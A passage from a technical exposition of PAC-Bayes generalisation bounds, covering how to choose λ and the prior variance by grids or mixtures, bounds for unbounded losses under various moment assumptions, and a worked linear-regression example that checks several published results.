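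Such a coarse list works because the margin is flat near its minimum. If λ is c times its best value, the two terms of the margin, which are equal at the best λ, are multiplied by 1/c and by c. The margin therefore grows by the factor

(c + 1/c)/2.

If a grid doubles at each step and covers the best value, some candidate is within a factor of √2 of that value, and its margin is at most 6% larger than the smallest possible. Being off by a factor of 2 makes the margin 25% larger. The value λ = 100 is off by a factor of 40, so its margin is 20 times too large.

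### Range and spacing

A grid needs to cover only the values of λ that could be best in some useful case. In the example, the best λ is never below √(8n·ln(1/δ)) = 490, its value when the divergence is zero. It exceeds 4n = 40,000 only if A exceeds 2n, which makes the margin greater than 1. The seven powers of two from 512 to 32,768 therefore suffice. The list from 1 to 8,192 includes nine values that can never be best, and it stops too early for posteriors with a divergence well above 1,700.

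The table compares several grids in the running example. The last column gives the margin when the best λ falls at the least favourable point between two candidates.

| Candidates for λ | Number | Margin | Least favourable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of e from 1 to 8,103 | 10 | 0.1061 | 0.1143 |
| Powers of 2 from 1 to 8,192 | 14 | 0.1014 | 0.1076 |
| Powers of 2 from 512 to 32,768 | 7 | 0.1012 | 0.1074 |
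| Steps of 10% from 512 to 41,052 | 47 | 0.1017 | 0.1018 |
| Every whole number from 1 to 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.1030 | 0.1030 |

Alquier describes an arithmetic grid of whole numbers and a geometric grid of powers of e. John Langford and Rich Caruana used the geometric grid in 2001, and Catoni used it later. The arithmetic grid adds ln n to A, while the geometric grid adds only about ln ln n, because its number of candidates grows with the logarithm of the range.

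The best spacing between candidates depends on the size of A. Wide spacing loosens the bound when the best value falls between candidates, and narrow spacing loosens it by adding more candidates. Balancing these effects gives a ratio of about exp(√(2/A)) between neighbours. The ratio is 1.1 for A = 200, so steps of 10% are close to ideal, and 1.9 for A = 5, so doubling is about right. The user has to choose the spacing from a rough guess of the divergence, but the choice affects only the size of the bound, not its validity.

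If the divergence is very small, even a short grid may loosen the bound more than the better choice of λ tightens it. Flynn and colleagues tried three ways of setting λ in a Bernstein-type bound for bandit problems: a fixed value, a union bound, and sample splitting, which uses part of the data to choose λ and the rest to evaluate the bound. The fixed value gave the best bounds. They explain that the minimum is flat, so any reasonable λ is almost as good as the best one. The grid also matters more when A is small. In a problem with ten actions and a uniform prior over them, the KL divergence is at most ln 10 = 2.3. With δ = 0.05, a grid of 14 candidates raises A from 5.3 to 7.9, and the best possible margin in Hoeffding's form by 22%. In the running example, the same grid raises the margin by less than 1%, whereas setting aside a tenth of the sample to choose λ would raise it by 5%.

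### Infinite grids and continuous ranges

The candidates need not share δ equally. If candidate k gets a share p_k of δ, fixed in advance, and the shares sum to at most 1, the bound for that candidate contains ln(1/(p_k·δ)). This allows infinitely many candidates, because shares such as 1/(k(k+1)) for k = 1, 2, 3, ... sum to exactly 1. If the candidates are the powers of two starting at 1, then 4,096 gets a share of 1/182 and a margin of 0.1020, and λ has no upper limit. A user who expected the best λ to be near 4,096 could give that value half of δ and spread the other half over the rest. The margin would then be 0.1009, smaller than with any grid in the table.

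Rounding extends a bound proved on a grid of λ values to a continuous range. Alquier rounds any λ between 1 and n down to a whole number and applies the bound there, so the KL term has λ − 1 in the denominator instead of λ. On a grid of powers of e, rounding down can shrink λ by a factor of almost e, so the KL term has to be multiplied by e. The best margin is then 0.167, compared with 0.106 from evaluating the ten candidates directly. The rounded formula is useful in proofs, but a program should evaluate the candidates. It should also use the actual number of candidates, which is ten for the powers of e between 1 and 10,000, instead of the ln n = 9.2 in Alquier's formula.

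Banerjee and Montúfar give a version in which the user chooses the rounding factor α > 1. For losses between 0 and 1 and any λ up to n, the margin is

α·(KL(ρ‖π) + ln((log_α √n + e)/δ))/λ + λ/(8n).

With α = 1.01 the smallest margin in the example is 0.1028.

An alternative to summing over candidates is to average over λ with a probability density, which Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues call the method of mixtures. With a Gaussian density centred at zero with standard deviation s, Hoeffding's limit allows an exact calculation, and the margin becomes

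√((1/(2n) + 2/s²)·(A + ½·ln(1 + s²/(4n)))).

No λ remains, but the user has to fix a new parameter, s, in advance. The choice of s hardly affects the margin, which is 0.1016 at s = 4,000 and at most 0.1032 for any s between 1,000 and 40,000. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues object that the method needs an exponential inequality of a particular form, which may not hold for other kinds of loss.

### A grid over the prior's variance

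The same device lets the sample choose between priors. The variance σ² of a Gaussian prior is the usual case, because a poor value can cost far more than a poor λ. For a posterior with mean m and variance s² in each of d directions, the KL formula for two Gaussians is smallest at

σ² = s² + ‖m‖²/d,

where it equals (d/2)·ln(σ²/s²). This best variance depends on m and s, which come from the sample.

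Suppose d = 1,000, s² = 0.01 and ‖m‖² = 5. With a prior variance of 1 the divergence is 1,810, while the best variance, 0.015, would give 203. A user who allows the 14 variances 1, ½, ¼ and so on down to 2⁻¹³ can pick 1/64, which also gives 203 to the nearest whole number. The 14 variances and the seven values of λ from the table make 98 pairs, so the logarithm becomes ln(98/0.05) = 7.6. The margin is 0.103, compared with 0.316 if the variance is fixed at 1 and λ has the same seven values.

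Flynn and colleagues note that Langford and Caruana, and later Dziugaite and Roy in their work on neural networks, selected the prior's variance in this way. They also describe an equivalent construction in which the prior is the mixture of all the candidate priors π_j with weights p_j. The mixture's density is at least p_j times that of π_j, so the divergence of ρ from the mixture is at most KL(ρ‖π_j) + ln(1/p_j). The mixture is a single prior fixed in advance, so the original theorem applies unchanged.

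Candidate values of σ² need more careful spacing than those of λ. If σ² is c times its best value, the divergence rises by (d/2)·(1/c − 1 + ln c), which is proportional to the number of parameters d. If each candidate is double the last, this increase can reach 30 for a thousand parameters and 30,000 for a million. With steps of 1%, the increase for a million parameters falls to about 6. Covering the same range then takes about 900 candidates, which adds only ln 900 ≈ 6.8.

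### Bounds that hold for every λ at once

Some bounds need no grid because λ enters only after the probabilistic part of the proof. The main example is the kl bound, which equals Catoni's bound for all λ at once with an extra ln(2√n). After computing the kl bound p by bisection, the user can recover the λ at which Catoni's expression equals it:

λ = n·ln(p(1 − r(ρ)) / (r(ρ)(1 − p))).

In the running example, p = 0.0627 and λ is about 11,900. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues observe that, for fixed λ, the Gibbs posterior with that λ minimises the bound, so the user can improve the posterior by alternating between updating it and updating λ. However, the bound is not convex in λ, and they call finding its global optimum tedious.

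Catoni's original bound with a grid is about as tight as the kl bound. With the 47 candidates in the table, it gives 0.0625, slightly less than the kl bound's 0.0627, because ln 47 is smaller than ln(2√n) = ln 200. The kl bound is simpler and needs no grid.

The bound of Thiemann, Igel, Wintenberger and Seldin, with its parameter t between 0 and 2, was already among the closed formulas derived from the kl bound. Seldin's derivation shows why t is free. Let B be the right-hand side of the kl inequality. A refinement of Pinsker's inequality gives R(ρ) − r(ρ) ≤ √(2R(ρ)B). For any positive t, the square root is at most tR(ρ)/2 + B/t, and solving for R(ρ) gives the bound. That last step is algebra and holds for every t on every sample, so no further use of the union bound is necessary. The best t also has a formula:

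t = 2/(√(2r(ρ)/B + 1) + 1).

In the example it is 0.74. Seldin's alternating minimisation uses this formula to update t, and the Gibbs posterior with λ = tn to update ρ. Thiemann and his co-authors give conditions under which the bound, with the best posterior inserted for each t, is quasiconvex (here, has a single valley), so the alternation reaches the lowest point. They also give examples where the alternation fails to reach it.

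Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues divide up the possible outcomes instead of the values of λ. For Hoeffding's form, let cell k contain the outcomes in which the KL divergence lies between k − 1 and k, for k from 1 to n. Within a cell the divergence is at most k, so the best λ for that worst case, √(8n(k + ln(n/δ))), is known before the sample arrives. Each cell gets δ/n, and the union bound covers them all. Since k is less than KL(ρ‖π) + 1, the margin is at most

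√((KL(ρ‖π) + 1 + ln(n/δ))/(2n)).

In the example this is 0.1032. Leaving out outcomes where the divergence exceeds n loses little, because the margin would be above 0.7 there anyway. A variant with infinitely many cells and unequal shares of δ also covers those outcomes and gives 0.1037. Cells whose edges grow by a factor of e would reduce the logarithm but multiply the divergence by e, which gives 0.166.

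For bounded losses, this method is slightly looser than a doubling grid, and its λ values, one per cell, also form a grid. But the user doesn't need a formula for the best λ and only has to know that one can minimise the bound within each cell. This is useful for unbounded losses, where the upper bound on the moment term can be more complicated than Hoeffding's.

### Signs of a bad grid

If the smallest bound occurs at the first or last candidate, the grid is probably too short. For example, with Catoni's exact form, the best of the 14 powers of two is the last, 8,192, which gives a bound of 0.0649, while a perfect λ of about 11,750 gives 0.0620. The reported bound is still valid, but adding 16,384 after seeing it would break the guarantee, because the 14 candidates have already used up all of δ. A user who is unsure of the range can give some of δ to more distant candidates from the start.

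Refining λ after seeing the result is a more serious fault, since it can invalidate the bound. One sign is a reported λ that equals √(8nA) to several digits, together with a formula that contains ln(1/δ) rather than ln(L/δ). The fault can't be detected from the size of the bound, because the improper and proper margins are so close (0.1007 and 0.1014 in the running example). Every value that could have been reported counts towards L, including those from earlier runs with a different grid. Refining also gains little. With the 14 powers of two, moving λ from 4,096 to the exact minimum would have reduced the margin by 0.000005.

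## Replacing the moment term when the loss is unbounded

Practitioners train many models with losses that have no upper limit, such as the squared error and the cross-entropy. The cross-entropy, common in classification, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct label. It is 6.9 for a probability of one in a thousand, 13.8 for one in a million, and infinite for zero. Hoeffding's replacement for Ψ contains the largest possible loss C, and the kl and Catoni bounds require dividing by C, so none of them gives a finite number for these losses.

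### Why the sample alone is not enough

A finite bound on an unbounded loss needs an assumption about the tails of the loss, that is, about how likely extreme values are. Suppose a predictor has a loss of one million on one input in a million and zero on all others. Its true risk is 1, but with probability 0.99 a sample of 10,000 examples contains none of the high-loss inputs, so the empirical risk is zero. A bound that holds on 95% of samples, whatever the distribution, must therefore be at least 1 when every sampled loss is zero. If the rare loss were a billion, the bound would have to be at least 1,000. Because the rare loss can be arbitrarily large, the bound would have to be infinite.

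The moment term can be infinite even in a simple problem. Let the input be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the correct output always be 0, and let the predictor multiply the input by a weight w. The squared error is w² when the input is 1, so the true risk R is w²/2. A sample of only zeros has probability 2⁻ⁿ and empirical risk r = 0, so on that sample exp(λ(R − r)) equals exp(λw²/2). If the prior for w is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of exp(λw²/2) over the prior is infinite for every λ ≥ 1, however large n is. Useful values of λ are in the hundreds or thousands. For any single w the average over samples is finite, so the moment term is infinite because of the prior's large weights.

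### The standard assumptions

For one predictor h and one example, let

Λ_h(t) = the logarithm of the average of exp(t(R(h) − ℓ)), for t > 0,

where ℓ is the loss of h on the example. This is a cumulant generating function (CGF), which describes how a random quantity spreads around its mean. If the examples are independent, Ψ(λ, n) is the logarithm of the prior average of exp(nΛ_h(λ/n)), so an upper limit on Λ_h gives one on Ψ. The table lists the usual assumptions, strongest first. Each has to hold for every predictor to which the prior gives weight.

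| Assumption | Limit on Λ_h(t) | Limit on Ψ(λ, n) | The user supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian | t²v/2 | λ²v/(2n) | v |
| Sub-gamma | t²v/(2(1 − ct)) for t < 1/c | λ²v/(2(n − cλ)) for λ < n/c | v and c |
| Bounded CGF | ψ(t) for t < b | nψ(λ/n) for λ < bn | the function ψ |
| Finite second moment, loss never negative | t²M/2 | λ²M/(2n) | M, a limit on the average of ℓ² |

A sub-Gaussian loss falls below its mean no more often than a Gaussian variable with variance v would. Hoeffding's lemma is the special case v = C²/4. At the best λ, the margin is √(2vA/n), where A is again KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ). In the running example, n = 10,000 and A = 203, so the margin is 0.201 if we assume v = 1. If the correct v is 4, the margin should be 0.403, and we can't detect the mistake with certainty from the sample.

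Sub-gamma losses may fall far below their mean more often than sub-Gaussian losses, with a tail like that of an exponential variable. The constant c sets the scale of that tail, and Bernstein's inequality for bounded losses is the case c = C/3. The margin grows to √(2vA/n) + cA/n, which is 0.222 for v = c = 1. Germain and colleagues assumed sub-gamma losses for linear regression.

Bounding the CGF by a function ψ covers both cases, since ψ can be any convex function that starts at zero with zero slope. Banerjee and Montúfar proved the general bound of this type, with λ fixed in advance. Dividing up the outcomes by the size of the KL divergence, as described earlier, removes λ. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues developed this method for this setting, and for v = 1 the resulting bound is 0.207.

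For losses that are never negative, the assumption in the last row is enough for a bound of sub-Gaussian form, although it looks like the weakest in the table. This is because exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0. Setting x = tℓ and averaging shows that the mean of exp(−tℓ) is at most 1 − tR + t²M/2, which is at most exp(−tR + t²M/2). Multiplying by exp(tR) gives the limit in the table. Rivasplata and colleagues use this replacement, with M the largest second moment of any predictor. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar limit with 2·max(R², variance) in place of M. Its limit is never smaller, because the second moment is the sum of R² and the variance.

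An upper bound on the true risk fails when the sample's losses are too low, so only the lower tail matters, and a nonnegative loss has a short one. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give the example of a Pareto distribution that has a finite variance of ¾ but no CGF. Its upper tail is so heavy that its third moment is infinite, but its values never fall below 1, and subtracting 1 leaves the gap between true and empirical risk unchanged. The second moment M includes the squared mean, so the subtraction lowers it to 1, and this loss then has the same margin of 0.201 as the sub-Gaussian loss with v = 1. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) likewise points out that a central moment, which measures distance from the mean, can be much smaller than a raw one.

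Losses that can be negative, such as minus the logarithm of a probability density, may have a finite second moment and an infinite Λ_h(t) for every t > 0. The general theorem is then useless, but other proofs still work. The second-moment bound of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues has the margin

√(2S·(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(ξ/δ))/(3n)), with ξ = 2en(n + 1)²·ln(en).

Here S is the posterior's average squared loss on the sample, plus twice its average squared loss on new data, plus 1. If both averages are 1, the margin in the running example is 0.250. The average on new data is unknown, so the user has to supply an upper bound on it.

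### Constants that differ between predictors

A single sub-Gaussian constant for all predictors must be large enough for the worst one. Casado, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses*, trained the same image classifier in several ways. The variance of the cross-entropy was 2.21 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights and 12.6 for one trained on shuffled labels. A sub-Gaussian constant is never smaller than the variance, so a constant that holds for both networks makes the margin at least 2.4 times as large as a constant of 2.21 would.

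Maxime Haddouche and co-authors introduced the hypothesis-dependent range, or HYPE condition, in 2021. It requires a known function K(h) such that the loss of h never exceeds K(h). For losses that are never negative, Hoeffding's lemma, applied to each predictor separately, gives

Ψ(λ, n) ≤ ln of the prior average of exp(λ²K(h)²/(8n)).

Zhang and colleagues point out that cross-entropy meets the condition only if one also limits the inputs and the model. According to Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, the published bounds shrink more slowly with n than McAllester's when K(h) is the same for all predictors.

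Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, derive the range of the loss from a limit on the predictor's output. They assume that the output of h has length at most a(h), that the loss changes by at most L per unit of output, and that at output zero the loss is the same for every label. The losses of h then lie in an interval of width 2La(h), so the exponent above becomes λ²L²a(h)²/(2n). The result depends on the prior and the known limits L and a(h), but not on the data distribution.

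The logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy for two classes, shows how this works. Let the predictor be a weighted sum of 100 inputs, with weight vector w, and scale every input vector to length at most 1. The output then has size at most ‖w‖. For this loss the interval has width ‖w‖ instead of 2‖w‖, so the exponent is only λ²‖w‖²/(8n). If the prior is Gaussian with variance σ² in each of d directions, the average has a closed form:

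Ψ(λ, n) ≤ −(d/2)·ln(1 − λ²σ²/(4n)), for λ < 2√n/σ.

Suppose n = 10,000, δ = 0.05, and the posterior has variance 0.01 in each direction and a centre at distance 2 from zero. With a prior variance of 0.01, the KL divergence is 200, and the best λ, about 1,700, gives a margin of 0.157. With a prior variance of 1, the divergence falls to 183, but the margin rises to 1.47 because the wide prior gives weight to predictors with very large outputs, which dominate the exponential average.

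The PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bound of Casado and colleagues avoids the average over the prior. Its proof resembles that of the kl bound. Let Λ*_h(a) be the largest value over t of ta − Λ_h(t). Chernoff's inequality states that the gap R(h) − r(h) exceeds a with probability at most exp(−nΛ*_h(a)). It follows that the random number X = nΛ*_h(R(h) − r(h)) exceeds any positive c with probability at most exp(−c), whatever the predictor and the distribution. The average of exp(X(n − 1)/n) is therefore at most n. Taking φ(h) = (n − 1)Λ*_h(R(h) − r(h)) in the change of measure and applying Markov's inequality leaves KL(ρ‖π) + ln(n/δ) on the right. By definition, Λ*_h(a) is at least ta − Λ_h(t) for every t. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors and all t at once,

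R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(n/δ))/((n − 1)t) + Λ_ρ(t)/t,

where Λ_ρ(t) is the average of Λ_h(t) under the posterior. As with the kl bound, no grid is necessary. If each predictor has its own sub-Gaussian constant v(h), the best t gives the margin

√(2v(ρ)·(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(n/δ))/(n − 1)),

where v(ρ) is the posterior average of v(h).

In the logistic example, v(h) is ‖w‖²/4 and the posterior average of ‖w‖² is 5. The margin is 0.230 with the narrow prior and 0.221 with the wide one, so the Chernoff form is worse than the prior average when the prior is well chosen and far better when it is too wide. For fixed t, the Gibbs posterior no longer minimises the bound, because the minimiser also gives less weight to predictors with a large Λ_h(t).

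Casado and colleagues derive a similar bound for any loss that is constant when all parameters are zero and whose gradient with respect to the parameters has squared length at most G. Their margin has 2G times the average squared parameter norm in place of 2v(ρ), which gives 0.461 in the logistic example with the narrow prior. The limit on Λ_h that they quote would double this margin, but their printed formula is correct because Hoeffding's lemma gives a smaller limit.

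### Estimating the constants from data

Assumed constants may be wrong, and some researchers estimate them instead. Zhang and colleagues do so to train neural networks. Writing u for λ/n, they define a constant κ as the largest value, for u in a fixed interval, of

(1/u²) × the logarithm of the average of exp(u(R(h) − ℓ)) over the prior and over single examples.

Their margin is (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(un) + uκ. Because κ depends on the prior's variance, they compute it on a grid of variances and interpolate. At each grid point they draw ten networks from the prior and use averages over the training set in place of averages over new data. The theorems assume κ is known exactly, so the guarantee doesn't cover the error from using only ten networks and a finite sample, or from interpolating.

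The theorem also has a fault that a perfect estimate would not fix. The definition of κ averages the single-example moment over the prior, whereas Ψ averages its n-th power, which can be much larger. Consider a prior with weight 0.99 on a predictor that never errs and 0.01 on one that errs on a random half of all inputs. For u between 0.5 and 1, κ = 0.00128 satisfies the definition. With n = 10,000, δ = 0.05, u = 0.78 and a posterior that puts all its weight on the second predictor, the margin is 0.002. That predictor's empirical risk has a standard deviation of 0.005, so it falls below the true risk by more than 0.002 on about 35% of samples, whereas the theorem allows this on at most 5%. Calculating the constant from Ψ would give about 0.12, nearly a hundred times larger. Ten draws from the prior would miss the second predictor with probability 0.90.

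The method can still be a good training objective, judging by the test accuracies that Zhang and colleagues measured. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a nine-layer network reached 85.5%. The same procedure reached 78.5% with a sub-Gaussian bound and 78.4% with a bounded-CGF bound. Those two bounds hardly fell during training, and their values of 5.17 and 5.08 were above the untrained network's test loss of 2.30. The accuracies are not evidence that the method's bound holds with its stated probability.

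Estimation has gone further for dependent data, where the loss is bounded but the examples are not independent. Karagulyan and Alquier (2026), in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*, consider inputs that form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each input depends on the past only through the one before it. Their constant is the pseudo-spectral gap g, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how quickly the chain forgets its past. For losses between 0 and c and a λ below n/10 that is fixed in advance, the margin is

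2λc²(1 + 1/(ng))/(n − 10λ) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(λg).

The product ng can be described as an effective sample size. With 100 predictors, a uniform prior, 10,000 examples, c = 1 and δ = 0.05, the best margin is 0.086 for g = 1 and 0.32 for g = 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality for independent examples gives 0.020, so the Markov bound is over four times looser even when the chain has no memory (g = 1).

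Earlier work assumed a value for such constants, and the bound is wrong if the chain has a longer memory than assumed. Karagulyan and Alquier estimate g from the observed sequence, multiply the last term by 1 + ε, and add to δ the probability α that the estimate is off by more than a fraction ε. This formally accounts for the estimate's error, but α is itself unknown. For a chain with finitely many states, the upper limit on α contains g, the probability of the rarest state and an unspecified constant.

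The experiments set ε to 0.1/n^(1/3). With 10,000 observations and 20 states, the limit on α is then more than 10,000 times the unspecified constant, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless that constant is tiny. In the simulations, the bound with the estimated gap was nearly the same as the bound with the true gap whenever the sample was large enough for either to be non-vacuous. So the estimate seems accurate in practice, but the reported number has no proven confidence level.

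The infinite case is harder still. Karagulyan and Alquier treat inputs that equal a fixed multiple of the previous input plus Gaussian noise. There the allowance for relative error in the estimate is

24·√((9 + 4·ln(1/δ))/n)/g^(3/2),

which is 1.10 at best for 10,000 observations and δ = 0.05. It also contains the unknown g, unless the user assumes that n is large compared with a power of 1/g.

### Clipping and rescaling

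The simplest fix is to cap the loss ℓ at a value a, chosen in advance, and use a bound for bounded losses. Suppose the average cross-entropy is 0.3 on 10,000 examples and no loss exceeds 10. With a KL divergence of 200 and δ = 0.05, the kl bound gives 0.78 for a cap of 10 and 3.04 for a cap of 100.

The certificate then bounds only the clipped loss. If a predictor gives probability zero to the correct label on 1% of new inputs, those inputs add 0.1 to the clipped risk for a cap of 10, while the true cross-entropy is infinite. To bound the original loss, the user has to add the average of the part above the cap, an approach Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues attribute to work by Alquier in 2006. If the second moment of the loss is at most M and the cap is a, this average is at most M/(4a), because ℓ − a never exceeds ℓ²/(4a). With M = 1 and a cap of 10, this adds 0.025, for a total of 0.81. The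 second-moment bound without clipping is tighter under the same assumption, at 0.50.

Mapping the loss into the interval from 0 to 1 has the same drawback. Replacing ℓ with 1 − exp(−ℓ) turns the cross-entropy into the probability that the predictor gave to wrong labels. A bound on the average of this probability is meaningful, but it does not bound the average cross-entropy. Dividing the loss by a constant helps only if the loss has a known maximum.

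Changing the predictor is often better than changing the loss. With ten classes, mixing 99% of the predicted probabilities with 1% of a uniform distribution gives every label a probability of at least 0.001, so the cross-entropy never exceeds 6.91. The mixing raises the cross-entropy by at most 0.011 on any example. If the average rises from 0.30 to 0.31, the kl bound gives 0.69 for the full cross-entropy of the mixed predictor. Squared error can be bounded in the same way when the correct outputs lie in a known interval, by clipping the predictor's outputs to that interval.

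Clipping can also affect training. Zhang and colleagues compare their 85.5% with 78.3% to 79.4% for three bounds that need a bounded loss. But the sub-Gaussian and bounded-CGF bounds, which need no clipping, did no better than those three, so a loose constant seems to hurt training as much as clipping does.

### Are bounds for unbounded losses always oracle bounds?

None of these papers makes the claim in full. Casado and colleagues call both the general theorem and their own main theorem oracle bounds because they contain the unknown CGF. Zhang and colleagues write that, as far as they know, all existing bounds that assume only a finite second moment contain a moment over new data. The argument from rare, huge losses supports part of the claim, namely that if nothing limits the loss of a single predictor, a finite bound has to rest on some assumption that the sample can't confirm.

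Casado and colleagues offer a partial counterexample. They assume that Λ_h(t) is at most Ct²/2 times the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If the squared gradient never exceeds a known limit, a second PAC-Bayes bound lets them replace this unknown average with the sample average. They call the result fully empirical, but the user still has to supply C, which depends on the data distribution. C would also have to be small for the bound to be useful. For their network with the weight penalty, the average squared gradient is 519, so with 10,000 examples and a KL divergence of 200, the margin is at least 4.7·√C.

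The logistic example above is a stronger counterexample. The loss is unbounded over the whole set of predictors, yet the margin of 0.157 depends only on the sample size, the two Gaussians, δ and λ. The only condition on the inputs is that their length is at most 1, which the user can ensure by rescaling them. The argument from rare losses does not apply, because each individual predictor has a bounded loss.

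## Linear regression worked through, from the exact moment term to the number reported

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs, and its loss is usually the squared error. This loss is unbounded, but the moment term Ψ has an exact formula if the inputs and the noise are Gaussian, so we can calculate how much each replacement for Ψ loosens the bound. Germain and colleagues replaced Ψ with a simpler expression in 2016, and Shalaeva and colleagues derived the exact formula in 2019. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to recommender systems with hundreds of millions of weights.

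### The exact formula for Gaussian data

Suppose each input x is a vector of d independent Gaussian values with mean zero and variance σx². The correct output is y = w*·x + e, where w* is a fixed vector of weights and e is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σe². A predictor with weights w then makes the error

y − w·x = (w* − w)·x + e.

This is a sum of independent Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too, with mean zero and variance

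v = σx²‖w* − w‖² + σe².

The true risk is the average squared error, so R(w) = v.

The n errors on the sample are independent, so n·r(w)/v is a sum of n squared standard Gaussian variables. Such a sum has a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. If Q has this distribution, the average of exp(tQ), its moment-generating function, is (1 − 2t)^(−n/2) for t < ½. Setting t = −λv/n gives the average of exp(−λr(w)) over samples, which is (1 + 2λv/n)^(−n/2). Multiplying by exp(λv) and averaging over the prior gives

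Ψ(λ, n) = ln of the prior average of exp(λv) / (1 + 2λv/n)^(n/2).

(The printed proof has a sign error in the exponent and t = −λv/2, but its result is correct.)

The derivation uses no inequality, so it doesn't loosen the bound. But v depends on σx², σe² and w*, which describe the unknown data distribution, so the result is an oracle bound. Only someone who generated the data can evaluate it without assuming values for these quantities.

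### What the replacements cost

Germain and colleagues obtained a simpler expression by dropping the empirical risk. The squared error is never negative, so exp(−λr(w)) is at most 1, and only exp(λv) remains. Its average over a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σπ² has a closed formula. With c = 2σx²σπ² and λ < 1/c, it is

exp(λσe² + λσx²‖w*‖²/(1 − cλ)) / (1 − cλ)^(d/2).

Shalaeva and colleagues kept the denominator of the exact formula and simplified it. For positive a and b, (1 + a/b)^b is greater than exp(ab/(a + b)). With a = λv and b = n/2, the fraction is therefore at most exp(λ²v²/(λv + n/2)). Dropping λv from the denominator loosens this to exp(2λ²v²/n).

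The constant 2 is larger than necessary, since the inequality ln(1 + x) ≥ x − x²/2 gives exp(λ²v²/n). Even the second-moment bound for non-negative losses is tighter than Shalaeva's expression. Its exponent is 1.5λ²v²/n, because the second moment of a squared Gaussian error is 3v².

The table assumes that every predictor under the prior has true risk v = 1. The two middle columns give the limit on Ψ divided by λ, for λ = 10. The last column gives the whole margin at the best λ for n = 10,000 and KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) = 203, as in the running example.

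| Limit on Ψ | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | Best margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 0.088 | 0.0010 | 0.259 |
| λ²v²/n | 0.100 | 0.0010 | 0.285 |
| 2λ²v²/n, Shalaeva and colleagues | 0.200 | 0.0020 | 0.403 |
| λv, Germain and colleagues | 1.000 | 1.0000 | above 1 |

Dropping the empirical risk leaves a term that does not shrink as the sample grows, and the margin then exceeds the true risk at every sample size.

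Germain and colleagues tested their bound on synthetic data with 20 inputs, ‖w*‖ = ½, σx² = 1, σe² = 1/9 and a prior variance of 0.01. They set λ = n because the Gibbs posterior is then the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Their loss was the negative log-likelihood, which here is the squared error divided by 4, plus a constant. For samples of 10 to a million examples, the bound stayed at least 0.141 above the true risk. It was tighter at these sample sizes than two bounds for bounded losses, which they computed on a loss cropped to the interval from 1 to 4. Another bound, from Hoeffding's inequality with λ = n, was between 5.8 and 6.4. However, their Hoeffding term is four times too large, and the correct term, λ²C²/(8n), would have given a bound of about 2.4 to 3.0.

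The constant 0.141 is also poorly justified, because it comes from averaging single-example moments over the prior, a fault shared by the neural-network bound of Zhang and colleagues. With λ = n, the exact moment term in this experiment is finite only when there are fewer than 200 examples. For larger samples the general theorem gives no guarantee, although the plotted bound continues to a million examples. Shalaeva and colleagues restate the result with an explicit λ that must stay below 1/c, which rules out these cases.

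### How a Gaussian prior limits λ

The table treats all predictors alike, but a Gaussian prior gives some probability to predictors with arbitrarily large risks. Guo and colleagues found that Shalaeva's replacement is then infinite for every λ and n. The risk v grows with the square of the weights, so v² grows with their fourth power. The prior density falls only exponentially in their square, which cannot offset exp(2λ²v²/n). The tighter limit λ²v²/n fails for the same reason. The expression one step earlier in Shalaeva's derivation, exp(λ²v²/(λv + n/2)), is smaller than exp(λv), so it is finite whenever λ < 1/c. A user with a Gaussian prior should therefore stop at that step or evaluate the exact formula numerically.

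The finding also affects Shalaeva and colleagues' claim that the bound converges to the true risk if λ grows like a small power of n. They move a limit inside the prior average without checking that this is allowed. Guo and colleagues show that, for a fixed λ, Ψ tends to zero as n grows if the prior average of exp(λσx²‖w* − w‖²) is finite. Their proof uses the dominated convergence theorem, which allows the exchange if one function with a finite average lies above all the others. Here that function is exp(λv), Germain's replacement, which is useless as a value for Ψ but can be used to show that the exact Ψ tends to zero.

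The condition holds for every λ if the prior gives no weight to vectors beyond some length, but only for λ < 1/c if the prior is Gaussian. Guo and colleagues include the endpoint λ = 1/c, where their formula divides by zero. Beyond 1/c, the exact moment term itself is infinite for every n. So if λ grows with n while the Gaussian prior stays fixed, the bound eventually becomes infinite instead of converging.

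The limit on λ has a further consequence. Let m be the mean of the posterior. With a Gaussian prior centred at zero, KL(ρ‖π) is at least ‖m‖²/(2σπ²). Dividing by a λ below 1/(2σx²σπ²) gives more than

σx²‖m‖².

The prior variance has cancelled, and n does not appear. Neither a better variance nor more data can push the margin below this value.

In Germain's synthetic data, a predictor that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of 0.361, and the best possible predictor has 0.111. With a large sample, a posterior centred on w* has an empirical risk of at least about 0.111, and the bound adds a margin of more than 0.25, so the bound is no better than the risk of always predicting zero. The bound is lowest for a posterior centred halfway between zero and w*, but even there it stays above 0.236. For a fixed λ, the bound does not converge to the true risk as Ψ tends to zero, because the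 term KL(ρ‖π)/λ remains.

The floor depends on the distance between the centres of the prior and the posterior. Centring the prior on weights learned from separate data, as Guo and colleagues do in their experiment, makes this distance small.

### Several outputs and dependent examples

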